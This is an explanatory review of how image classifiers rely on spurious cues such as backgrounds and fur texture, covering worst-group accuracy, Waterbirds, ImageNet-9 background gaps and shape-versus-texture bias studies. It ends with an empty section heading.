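# Spurious background and fur cues in image classifiers

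## What does it mean for a classifier to use a spurious cue?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "sheep" or "bear". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks. The photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. Many layers of arithmetic turn the grid into a shorter list of numbers, called the representation, and a last layer turns the representation into a score for each label. The classifier returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on adjustable numbers inside the layers, called weights, and a network may have many millions of them.

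An algorithm sets the weights using a training set, a collection of photographs that people have already labelled. It changes the weights in small steps until the scores agree with the labels. It measures disagreement with a loss, a number that is close to zero when the correct label has a high score and grows as that score falls. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), seeks the weights with the lowest average loss over the training set. Every photograph counts equally in this average, and the loss does not depend on why a label is correct. Some recent models skip this stage through zero-shot classification, in which a model that has learned from general images and text compares a photograph with the written names of the classes. It needs no labelled photographs from the task itself.

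A classifier can lower its average loss by using any property of the pictures that correlates with the label. A core cue, also called a core, invariant or causal feature, belongs to the animal and stays linked to the label when the setting changes. For example, a sheep has the body shape of a sheep in a field, in a lorry or on a beach. A spurious cue, also called a spurious feature or attribute, correlates with the label in the training data but does not make the object what it is, such as white fur or the grass under the hooves. A classifier uses a cue if changing that cue, with the rest of the picture held fixed, changes the scores. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test images but relies on a spurious cue.

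### An invented flock

The following example is invented, with numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A training set holds 1,000 sheep and 1,000 bears.

| | White fur | Dark fur |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 950 | 50 |
| Bears | 50 | 950 |

The rule "white fur means sheep, dark fur means bear" labels all 950 white sheep and 950 dark bears correctly but gets all 50 dark sheep and 50 white bears wrong, so its average accuracy is 1,900 out of 2,000, or 95%. Each cell of the table is a group, which contains all the images that share one label and one value of the spurious cue. Dark sheep and white bears are minority groups because they are rare in training and the cue points to the wrong label. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group with the lowest score, which is 0% for this rule.

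A classifier can go wrong without following the fur rule strictly. White fur is 19 times as common among these sheep as among these bears (95% against 5%). If fur colour and visible shape are independent within each species, white fur multiplies the odds of "sheep" by 19, whatever the shape suggests. Suppose a white bear stands half hidden behind a rock, and the visible part of its outline favours "bear" by 10 to 1. The two cues together favour "sheep" by 19 to 10. "Sheep" is the best available answer for photographs from this collection, because most white animals with such an outline showing are sheep. Standard training is designed to find weights that give this answer, so the mistake is not caused by a bug.

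### Why the usual test misses a shortcut

Developers check a classifier on a test set of photographs that were not used in training. They usually create it by splitting one collection at random, so the test set has the same correlation as the training set. A random fifth of the invented collection would contain about 190 white sheep and 10 dark ones, so the fur rule would again score about 95%. A developer who looked only at the average would see a good classifier that makes occasional mistakes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test as a kind of contract that covers only average performance on future data from the same source.

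A toy experiment shows how several rules can pass the same test. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, because the stars and moons differed in shape, location and number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between location and category, which shows that its rule depended on location.

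From examples like this, Geirhos and colleagues classified decision rules by the images they can handle. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training images. An overfitting rule succeeds on those but fails on new images from the same source. A shortcut succeeds on both but fails on out-of-distribution images, which come from a setting where the training correlations do not hold. Only the intended solution succeeds on all three. A same-source test can therefore detect overfitting but cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. Which solution counts as intended is a human judgement, and they concede that it lies "in the eye of the beholder".

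A classifier can end up using a spurious cue in two ways. The cue may improve the score, as white fur does for the half-hidden bear. In a medical example from D'Amour and colleagues, surgeons' ink marks often surround skin lesions that doctors already suspect, so the predictor with the best test score has to use the ink. The cue may also be unnecessary because the object alone is enough to determine the label, but many sets of weights reach the same score and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues call this second case underspecification. They found that networks differing only in the random numbers used to start training can rely on different shortcuts.

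They propose stress tests, each designed to check for one particular weakness. A tester can report accuracy separately for each group, the lowest of which is the worst-group accuracy, collect images from a changed setting, or alter a single image and see whether the label changes. A related method uses cue-conflict images, in which two cues point to different labels, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

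### The definition in symbols

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, set out the notation that most of this research shares. An image x has a label y and a value a of the spurious attribute, and the pair g = (y, a) is its group. Standard training minimises the loss averaged over all groups, with each group weighted by its share of the data. Worst-group loss is the largest of the groups' own average losses. If every mistake costs 1 and every correct answer 0, the fur rule gives:

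- average error: 0.475 × 0 + 0.025 × 1 + 0.025 × 1 + 0.475 × 0 = 0.05
- worst-group error: the maximum of 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is 1

Worst-group accuracy also limits how far overall accuracy can fall when the proportions of white and dark animals change. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) considers every test set that can be made by mixing the same groups in new proportions. The hardest of these consists entirely of the worst group, so accuracy on any mixture is at least the worst-group accuracy, as long as the images within each group stay of the same kind.

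### A white bear on ice

A classifier that treats white fur as a cue for "sheep" will mislabel a polar bear. Suppose also that no training photograph contained ice. The weights will still produce some response to ice, as they do to any grid of numbers, but no training image corrected that response. Removing the classifier's reliance on fur would not fix this second problem.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures the two problems separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Correlation shift concerns properties that occur in both settings but whose link to the label changes. To calculate it, one adds up the changes in the label probabilities for each value of the property, weighted by how common that value is in both settings, and halves the total. If a new collection had equally many white and dark animals of each species, the correlation shift in fur colour relative to the invented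 training set would be 0.45. Diversity shift concerns values that occur in only one of the settings. If all training photographs showed grass and all new ones showed ice, diversity shift would be 1, its maximum.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Change is Hard*. They call a correlation spurious when an attribute goes with a label in training but not at test time. When the attribute is absent from training, they call the problem attribute generalisation, which they consider harder. A network can handle an unseen attribute only if it has learned core cues that still predict the label when that attribute is present.

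### Waterbirds

Real collections seldom come with a record of every background, so Sagawa and colleagues built one in which they controlled the cue. They started from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, whose photographs come with outlines of each bird accurate to the pixel. Seabirds such as gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl such as mallards, received the label "waterbird"; all others became "landbirds". The researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set 95% of each kind of bird stands on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without labels, lists the four counts:

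| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. In the validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird appears on land and half on water, because a test set as skewed as the training set would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them reliably. Sagawa and colleagues therefore calculate average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data. With standard training, their network scored 97.3% on this average and 60.0% on the worst group.

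Waterbirds tests for the fur problem but not the ice problem, because every background in the test set also occurs in training. Yang and colleagues therefore list it under spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance, but not attribute generalisation. Its images are also somewhat artificial because the birds are pasted onto the backgrounds. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn that cutting and pasting introduces unnatural lighting, edges, sizes and positions.

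### Is a correlated cue always a fault?

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that arises without a causal link between the variables, either by chance or because a third factor drives both. Few machine learning researchers use the term this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12 (4%). Most researchers instead objected to the cue on practical grounds, some for several reasons. In 126 papers (44%) the objection was that the correlation fails on new data, in 104 (36%) that the cue is irrelevant to the task, in 80 (28%) that it does harm, and in 53 (18%) that a person would not use it.

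None of these objections is decisive on its own. No correlation holds in every conceivable setting, so researchers who want cues to generalise have to specify the settings, and Bell and Wang find that they rarely do. Relevance depends on the available labels. ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish. One of the photographs shows a person posing with the catch, but only the fish counts as relevant because ImageNet has no label for "angler" or "person".

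*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. The paper also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds on water, from those that sampling creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the sampled pictures of waterbirds. It objects to the survey by Ye and colleagues, which defines the spurious attribute as non-predictive of the label. The objection is sound, because if all 1,000 invented sheep had been white and all the bears dark, white fur would have predicted the label perfectly without being part of what makes an animal a sheep.

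People also use context. According to the review *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language*, they recognise a car more easily on a road than on a lake, and can recognise some objects in a scene that nobody could identify in isolation. Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021), in *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, found that people named objects more accurately against a fitting scene, such as a bathroom behind a perfume bottle, than against an unfitting one. A close-up of a fitting material, such as tiles, had only a marginal effect. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, note that later researchers criticised the method of early experiments on context and had trouble replicating them. Geirhos and colleagues accept that context influences people, but add that human answers suffer much less than those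 of networks when the context is missing.

A classifier can therefore use context without being at fault. A polar bear's white coat is real information, and on sea ice a large white animal is far more likely to be a bear than a sheep. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues for keeping such cues. It treats data as coming from different environments, each with its own conditions, such as one place or one camera. A stable feature has the same relationship with the label in every environment, while an unstable feature's relationship with the label varies. The proposed method first labels photographs from a new place using only their stable features, then uses these provisional labels to learn what the unstable feature means there. For the bears, body shape would label most animals on the ice correctly, and from those labels the classifier could learn that white now goes with "bear".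 The paper proves that this works, given enough unlabelled images, if the stable feature is informative and the two kinds of feature are independent of each other once the label is fixed. Real photographs may not meet these conditions.

Bomatter and colleagues take a simpler approach. Their network makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object with its surroundings, and estimates its confidence p, between 0 and 1, in the first. The final answer gives weight p to the object-only prediction and 1 − p to the other. The network can therefore still recognize a clearly visible mug floating in mid-air, and can use the kitchen table to help identify a blurred one.

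Several authors would therefore criticize only cues that do harm. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) treats the link between oxen and green pasture as harmless in itself, and calls such a link a spurious correlation only when it leads to an error. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature correlated if it often occurs with a class but also occurs without it, spurious if the classifier learns to treat it as a sign of the class, and harmful if it is enough to produce the label when no object of that class is in the picture. Its example is the hummingbird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs and partly visible in another 15%. ImageNet classifiers label pictures of a feeder without any bird "hummingbird". They give the same label to pictures of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is one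 of the available classes, so the feeder also overrides a visible object.

By this standard, white fur is a harmful cue if the classifier labels a sheepskin rug or a fully visible white bear "sheep". The standard is useful because people can check it with ordinary photographs, without first agreeing on what makes something a sheep. But it is strict and can miss weaker cues. With a thousand classes, a cue far too weak to produce a label alone may still decide close cases, such as an animal half hidden behind a rock. Those errors show up only when someone counts them separately for each group.

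## How much do image classifiers depend on the background?

In the best-known example of a background shortcut, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a flawed classifier to test whether people notice when a classifier is right for the wrong reason. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

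The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mislabelled a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 named snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with the regions that had counted most towards each label. After that, only 3 trusted the classifier, and 25 named the snow. This small experiment measured how people judged a classifier. It gives no evidence on how often ordinary training produces one like this, because the researchers chose the training photographs to produce it.

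### Animals in unfamiliar places

Camera-trap photographs gave a better test because no photographer chooses the view. A camera trap is a fixed camera triggered by heat or motion, so its background hardly changes between pictures. Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They trained a network on images that ten of the cameras took on even days, then tested it on odd-day images from the same ten cameras and on images from nine cameras not used in training. The network mislabelled 19.06% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones.

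The background does not explain all of that increase. When the researchers trained and tested on pictures cropped closely around each animal, which removes most of the scenery, error still rose from 8.14% to 19.56%. The cameras also differed in type, lighting and the mix of species they photographed. The experiment therefore measures the total effect of moving to a new place, and the background accounts for an unknown part of it.

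The same paper opens with a widely copied illustration, in which a commercial service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The service labelled a third photograph, also of a cow by the water, "mammal" but not "cow".

Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics, collected similar mistakes with sheep. *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (Nautilus, 2018) reports that Microsoft's image-labelling service found sheep in several photographs of empty green hillsides. The programs she and her readers tried also mislabelled real sheep in unusual contexts, labelling sheep indoors as cats, sheep in someone's arms as dogs, and sheep painted orange as flowers. These anecdotes show that such errors happen but not how often, because people were looking for funny failures and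 nobody counted the successes.

### Taking photographs apart

To measure the background's share, a researcher has to change it and leave the object alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with part of ImageNet. They merged several hundred of its classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) and called the result ImageNet-9. It has 450 test photographs per class. They then edited the photographs as follows:

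1. They kept photographs in which ImageNet's annotators had drawn exactly one box around an object.
2. For background-only pictures, they removed everything in the box. A black rectangle would still reveal the object's size and position, so in one version they filled the hole with copies of a strip of the surrounding scenery.
3. For the other pictures, a program traced the object's outline inside the box, and the researchers discarded bad outlines from the test set by hand.
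4. They pasted each object onto the scenery of another photograph, either from the same class (Mixed-Same) or from a class chosen at random (Mixed-Rand).

The researchers call the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of mixed picture the background gap. Both kinds show traces of the pasting, so the gap comes mainly from the background's link to a class. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a widely used network, after two kinds of training.

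| Test pictures | Trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background of its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap (points) | 6.0 | 14.3 |

Guessing would score 11% on the background-only pictures. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained only on backgrounds reached about 40 to 50%, even on the original photographs, so backgrounds carry a good deal of information about the label. The background gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes, a difference the researchers could not explain. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs of the same classes did not noticeably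 change it.

For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the classifier give the background's class instead of the object's. They searched many backgrounds for the worst one, and a typical background does far less damage. Even the most misleading insect background made the classifier label only about half of the non-insect objects "insect". The researchers also report that a classifier needed the background for about 35% of the test photographs, meaning that it labelled the original correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. That 35% includes photographs it got wrong because of the pasting itself.

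More accurate networks were less easily misled by backgrounds. Among those trained on all of ImageNet, the gap was 13.6 points for the least accurate and 7.8 for the most accurate. Accuracy on backgrounds alone also tended to rise, from 15.7% to 20.6% for the same two networks. The better networks had learned more about both backgrounds and objects, and they more often classified by the object when the two conflicted. Training could also remove most of the dependence on backgrounds. A network trained on Mixed-Rand pictures, where the background is uninformative, scored 17.3 points higher on such pictures than one trained on the originals, but lost some accuracy on ordinary photographs.

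Adding noise avoids the need to paste. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected exact outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, a dataset they call RIVAL10. They added random speckle either to the object or to everything around it and compared the damage. If a_fg is the accuracy with a noisy object, a_bg the accuracy with a noisy background, and ā the mean of the two, then

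relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that mean, so the measure ranges from −1 (only background noise lowers accuracy) to 1 (only object noise does). A classifier with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise would score 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33.

Most networks depended more on the object than on the background, but this varied greatly by class. Background noise often did more harm than noise on the object for ships, which are usually pictured with water, and birds, which are usually pictured with twigs. Adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors, made ResNets depend more on the background. So did contrastive training, in which a network learns to match pictures with altered copies of themselves or with their captions.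 Transformers, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a grid of patches, relied more on the object as the noise grew and performed well when the researchers greyed out the background.

Moayeri and colleagues also checked heatmaps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most, much like the explanations in the wolf experiment. The noise test had revealed large differences between the networks, but their heatmaps all covered the objects about equally well. A heatmap can reveal a crude shortcut such as snow, but it is a poor measure of how strongly a network depends on that shortcut.

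### When the object is missing

A classifier that has learned to associate a background with a class may predict that class even when the image contains no object. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested this in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* with versions of Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained networks with 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds on the matching background, then tested them on land and water scenes without birds. A detector was supposed to reject these scenes using a score computed from the network's outputs, with the threshold set to accept 95% of pictures with birds.

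With 50% matching, when the background carries no information about the label, 59.9% of the empty scenes passed as birds. The figure was 74.2% with 70% matching and 74.4% with 90%. This rise is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs, which was 12 to 13 points. The rise was steeper for less closely related pictures. Photographs of house numbers passed as birds 15.3% of the time with 50% matching and 43.9% with 90%.

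The networks classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as "landbird", so they had learned to associate the scenery with the type of bird. This does not explain the high pass rate at 50% matching, which probably occurred because every training picture had such scenery, so the scenery alone resembled the training data. Better detectors did not solve the problem. One that compared representations instead of outputs accepted only 0.8% of unrelated pictures at 70% matching, but still accepted 69.4% of the bird-free scenes.

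Waterbirds has one cue, which its makers added deliberately. Neuhaus and colleagues, who found the hummingbird feeder cue, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for unplanned cues. A network's last layer multiplies each number in the representation by a weight for the class and adds up the products. For each class, the researchers applied principal component analysis to these products across all the class's training photographs, to find the directions in which the products vary most. Each direction tends to pick out a recurring kind of picture, such as hummingbirds at feeders.

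A person then examined ten directions per class. For each direction, they saw the five training photographs that scored highest on it, with heatmaps, and an artificial picture that a program had made by altering a plain grey image to raise the score. They marked the direction as spurious if the artificial picture mainly showed something other than the class, all five photographs contained that thing, and the heatmaps centred on it. The search took about 13 hours, and 322 cues in 233 classes remained after a second person checked the results.

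Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. In spurious class extension, the cue alone produces the label, as with the empty feeder. Their classifiers also labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Ordinary test sets rarely catch these errors because few of their pictures show the cue alone. In the second kind, the spurious shared feature, two classes share a cue but one has it more often. Jets of water appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, so the classifiers labelled many fountains "fireboat". These errors do lower accuracy on ordinary test sets.

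The researchers turned 100 of the cues into a test, Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 real photographs of each cue without the object. The score is the chance that a classifier gives a higher probability for the class to a photograph of the real object than to one of the cue alone. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that cannot tell the two apart scores 0.5. Five networks trained only on the standard 1,000 classes scored between 0.63 and 0.88. Four that were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, scored between 0.89 and 0.92. The larger version has classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders, so a network can learn that a feeder is a separate object. Three networks first trained on other very large collections scored no higher, between 0.88 and 0.92.

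These scores are useful for comparing networks, but they overstate how often a random feeder or leaf causes an error, because the researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already misclassified it.

### What share of ordinary errors?

The experiments so far use pictures edited or selected to mislead classifiers. ImageNet's ordinary test photographs contain fewer such cases. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* sorts the mistakes of 962 networks by cause. It attributes a mistake to a spurious correlation when the predicted class is absent from the picture but often appears with a class that is present. For example, a photograph of a person in a ski mask in the Alps was labeled "ski" although it showed no skis.

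By this rule, co-occurring objects explain up to 15% of the strongest networks' errors on man-made things, making them the second-largest cause the method identifies for that category. The share grows as networks become more accurate, because other kinds of error decline faster. It is much smaller and roughly constant for animals and other organisms. Most mistakes on animals are confusions between similar species.

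The rule undercounts in two ways. It assigns the mildest cause when several fit, and it leaves out cases where a network misses an object because the usual surroundings are absent, as with the cow on the beach. Its results for individual pictures also differ from people's judgments. A panel of experts reviewed 378 errors of one very large network and attributed 52 (14%) to spurious correlation. The automatic method attributed 31 (8%) to it, and only 7 errors were on both lists. Both shares are modest, but neither list reliably identifies which errors were due to spurious correlation.

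### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements cover more networks, use better controls, and still show a clear dependence on the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks, including transformers and models trained on images paired with text. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, used a program to fill the holes, and had a person check each result. This produced 1,137 empty scenes and objects from 918 classes.

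Six representative networks identified the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, out of 1,000 possible classes, when shown only the scene with the object removed. Networks' accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower on images of the object alone against black, white or noise than on the original photographs. Networks therefore rely mostly on the object, but the background also helps them classify it.

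The researchers then placed objects in scenes that matched them to varying degrees. They measured the mismatch between an object and a scene's original class by how differently ten trained classifiers weight the two classes in their last layers. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the best-matched to the worst-matched pairs, and it fell for all 35 networks. The curve had a different shape when they measured mismatch by distances in a dictionary of word meanings instead. Some scenes, mostly man-made ones, made mismatched objects easier to recognise.

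Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether the same backgrounds are hard for different classifiers. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the assignment of eight kinds of background to eight kinds of object that lowered accuracy most, then tested it on other classifiers and new photographs. To separate the effect of the background from that of pasting, Li counted only the 14 classifiers whose accuracy barely changed when each object was pasted back into its own photograph. They scored 50.3% on random assignments and 43.7% on the hardest one.

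Most of this drop came from a few objects, above all airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Rarity alone cannot explain both, because 37% of the airplane pictures in the collection that supplied the photographs also contain a building, while only 2% of the truck pictures contain sea. Grass and sea each lowered the first 20 classifiers' accuracy on cats by about 24 points compared with plain grey, but no background lowered their accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog classes, and Li's scoring adds up their probabilities, which may favor the answer "dog".

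In Li's test, as in that of Xiao and colleagues, the weakest classifiers lost the most. Classifiers trained on extra data also lost less. On the new photographs, 15 classifiers trained on ImageNet alone lost 7.2 points, while 5 trained on further data lost 4.6. Five classifiers are too few to show that the extra data caused the difference. However, *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that transformers with advanced pretraining, such as DINOv2, had a larger background gap on ImageNet-9 than ordinary networks trained on ImageNet with modern methods. The smallest gap in that comparison was 2.4 points, for a network that first finds the object and then hides everything else from its second stage.

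Results on ImageNet-9 also allow a rough comparison over time. The image-and-text model introduced in *LeVLJEPA* (2026), with a last layer trained on the nine classes, scored 96.96% on the original photographs, 91.01% on Mixed-Same and 79.75% on Mixed-Rand. The 11.3-point gap between the last two scores was the smallest among the models in that paper, but it is only a little below the 13 to 22 points of the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes in 2020. Other image-and-text models also react to the background. In *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), changing the scenery behind pasted birds shifted accuracy in the expected direction in all 12 comparisons.

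Diffusion classifiers, a recent design, are more vulnerable to background changes than their predecessors. A diffusion classifier adds noise to a photograph, has an image generator reconstruct it once for each class name, and picks the name that gives the smallest error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that accuracy fell from 91.43% to 76.76% when the background's colour changed and to 72.38% when its texture changed. A conventional baseline scored 92.00% and 90.10% on the same pictures. Diffusion classifiers add up the error over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small animal.

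Bersch and colleagues examined where recognition fails inside conventional transformers. In some errors, many image patches supported the correct class but the final answer was wrong. The correct class was nearly always among the top five, and a rule that used the patches to choose between the two leading answers raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures used to tune it. However, as the mismatch between object and scene grew, most of the added errors were ones in which few patches showed any sign of the object.

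## Do classifiers recognise animals by their fur or by their shape?

A classifier that ignored the background could still label an animal for the wrong reason. A photograph of a sheep includes both the animal's outline and its wool, so accuracy on such photographs cannot show which of the two the classifier uses.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks rely more on overall shape or on texture, meaning surface patterns. Many researchers had long assumed the shape hypothesis, in which early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognise whole objects. Earlier findings already favoured the texture hypothesis. Networks could still label pictures after a program had destroyed the overall layout and kept the textures, but they did badly on sketches, which have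 outlines and no texture.

### A cat with elephant skin

The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bear, elephant, car and bottle. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category, which for animals were typically patches of skin or fur. They kept only pictures that four standard networks all labelled correctly, so the networks could recognise each object and texture on its own before the researchers combined the two.

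The object and texture photographs were combined by style transfer. In this method, a program adjusts a picture's pixels so that a trained network's responses at each position resemble its responses to the object photograph, which preserves the layout. At the same time, the program makes the correlations between different responses, taken over the whole picture, resemble those for the texture photograph, which reproduces the surface pattern.

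The best-known of the 1,280 resulting cue-conflict images is a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71% probability of being a "tabby cat". It gave the combined image a 64% probability of being an "Indian elephant", and split nearly all the rest between "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan".

Ten people labelled the same 1,280 images. They saw each one for less than a third of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then clicked one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For people and networks alike, Geirhos and colleagues counted the answers that matched the shape and those that matched the texture:

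shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture).

People's shape bias was 95.9%. The four networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16), so each gave more texture answers than shape answers.

The formula leaves out every answer that matched neither cue, and there were many. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The measured bias also depends on which labels the networks can choose from. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all their classes, average accuracy on the cue-conflict images was 4% for shape and 21% for texture. It rose to 20% and 30% when they restricted the choice to the test's own categories. Those averages imply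 shape biases of 16% and 40% respectively.

Some of the human preference for shape may come from textures that people could not identify. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes or the textures in images and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the cue-conflict images was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

### Shapes without their usual surface

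Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, reached a similar conclusion by a simpler method. They filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object and showed them to VGG-19, a relative of VGG-16. The network ranked the correct label for the shape first for only 5 of the 40, and 209th on average. It relied more on shape than texture for manufactured and rigid objects, but more on texture for animals. Forty pictures are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference matters here because most of the classes at issue are animals.

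*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes further tests by the same group. Networks did badly on glass ornaments that people easily recognised, and could not classify outline drawings at all. The researchers then scrambled the positions of the parts in silhouettes that networks had classified correctly, which destroys the global shape but keeps many of the local edges. They concluded that networks use local shape, such as the angle between neighbouring edges, but not the overall arrangement of the parts.

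Scrambling a silhouette tests whether a network needs the arrangement of its parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) introduced a test of whether a network can use arrangement to tell objects apart, and applied it to 86 networks. Each pair of images has the same local textures, rearranged to show two different objects, and a network gets credit only if it recognises both. Texture alone cannot separate the two images, and being good at texture does not lower a network's score, as it would in a ratio of shape to texture.

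People still appear to be better than networks at using global shape. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026), a news article, describes a September 2026 study in *iScience* led by Biyu J. He of New York University. The researchers separately altered the global shape, internal parts and texture of objects such as cats, butterflies and cars in pictures. More than 200 networks did worse than people when only global shape remained. The article gives no accuracy figures, so it supports the claim that people do better but doesn't show by how much. It also presents the difference as a structural fault of the networks, but agreement among 200 networks cannot establish that if most of them learned from similar photographs.

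### Training on paintings

Texture may be enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that can use only small squares of a picture and cannot relate distant parts to each other. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

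To break the link between texture and label, the researchers created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The outlines mostly survived, but the brushwork carried no information about the class. When trained and tested on these pictures, a BagNet reached 10.0% accuracy and a ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. The ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81% on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22% after standard training.

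After training on Stylized-ImageNet alone, the share of ordinary photographs for which the network ranked the correct class first fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet, then again on ImageNet alone, raised it to 76.7%. A system for locating objects in photographs also improved when it used that network, from 70.7 to 75.1 on a 100-point scale. Networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet were more robust to most kinds of image distortion, but not to blur.

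Geirhos and colleagues attributed this robustness to the shape-based representation. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites later work suggesting that painted training pictures can improve robustness whether or not shape bias plays a part. The 81% result still shows that a network with the same architecture can learn to rely mainly on either cue, depending on its training pictures.

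Less drastic changes also affect the preference. Most training programs use augmentation, which means randomly altering the photographs, for instance by cropping or blurring them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that augmentation had a much larger effect on texture bias than either the training objective or the architecture. Cropping could matter because a tight crop can cut away a sheep's outline and leave a patch of wool that still carries the label "sheep".

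### Removing one cue at a time

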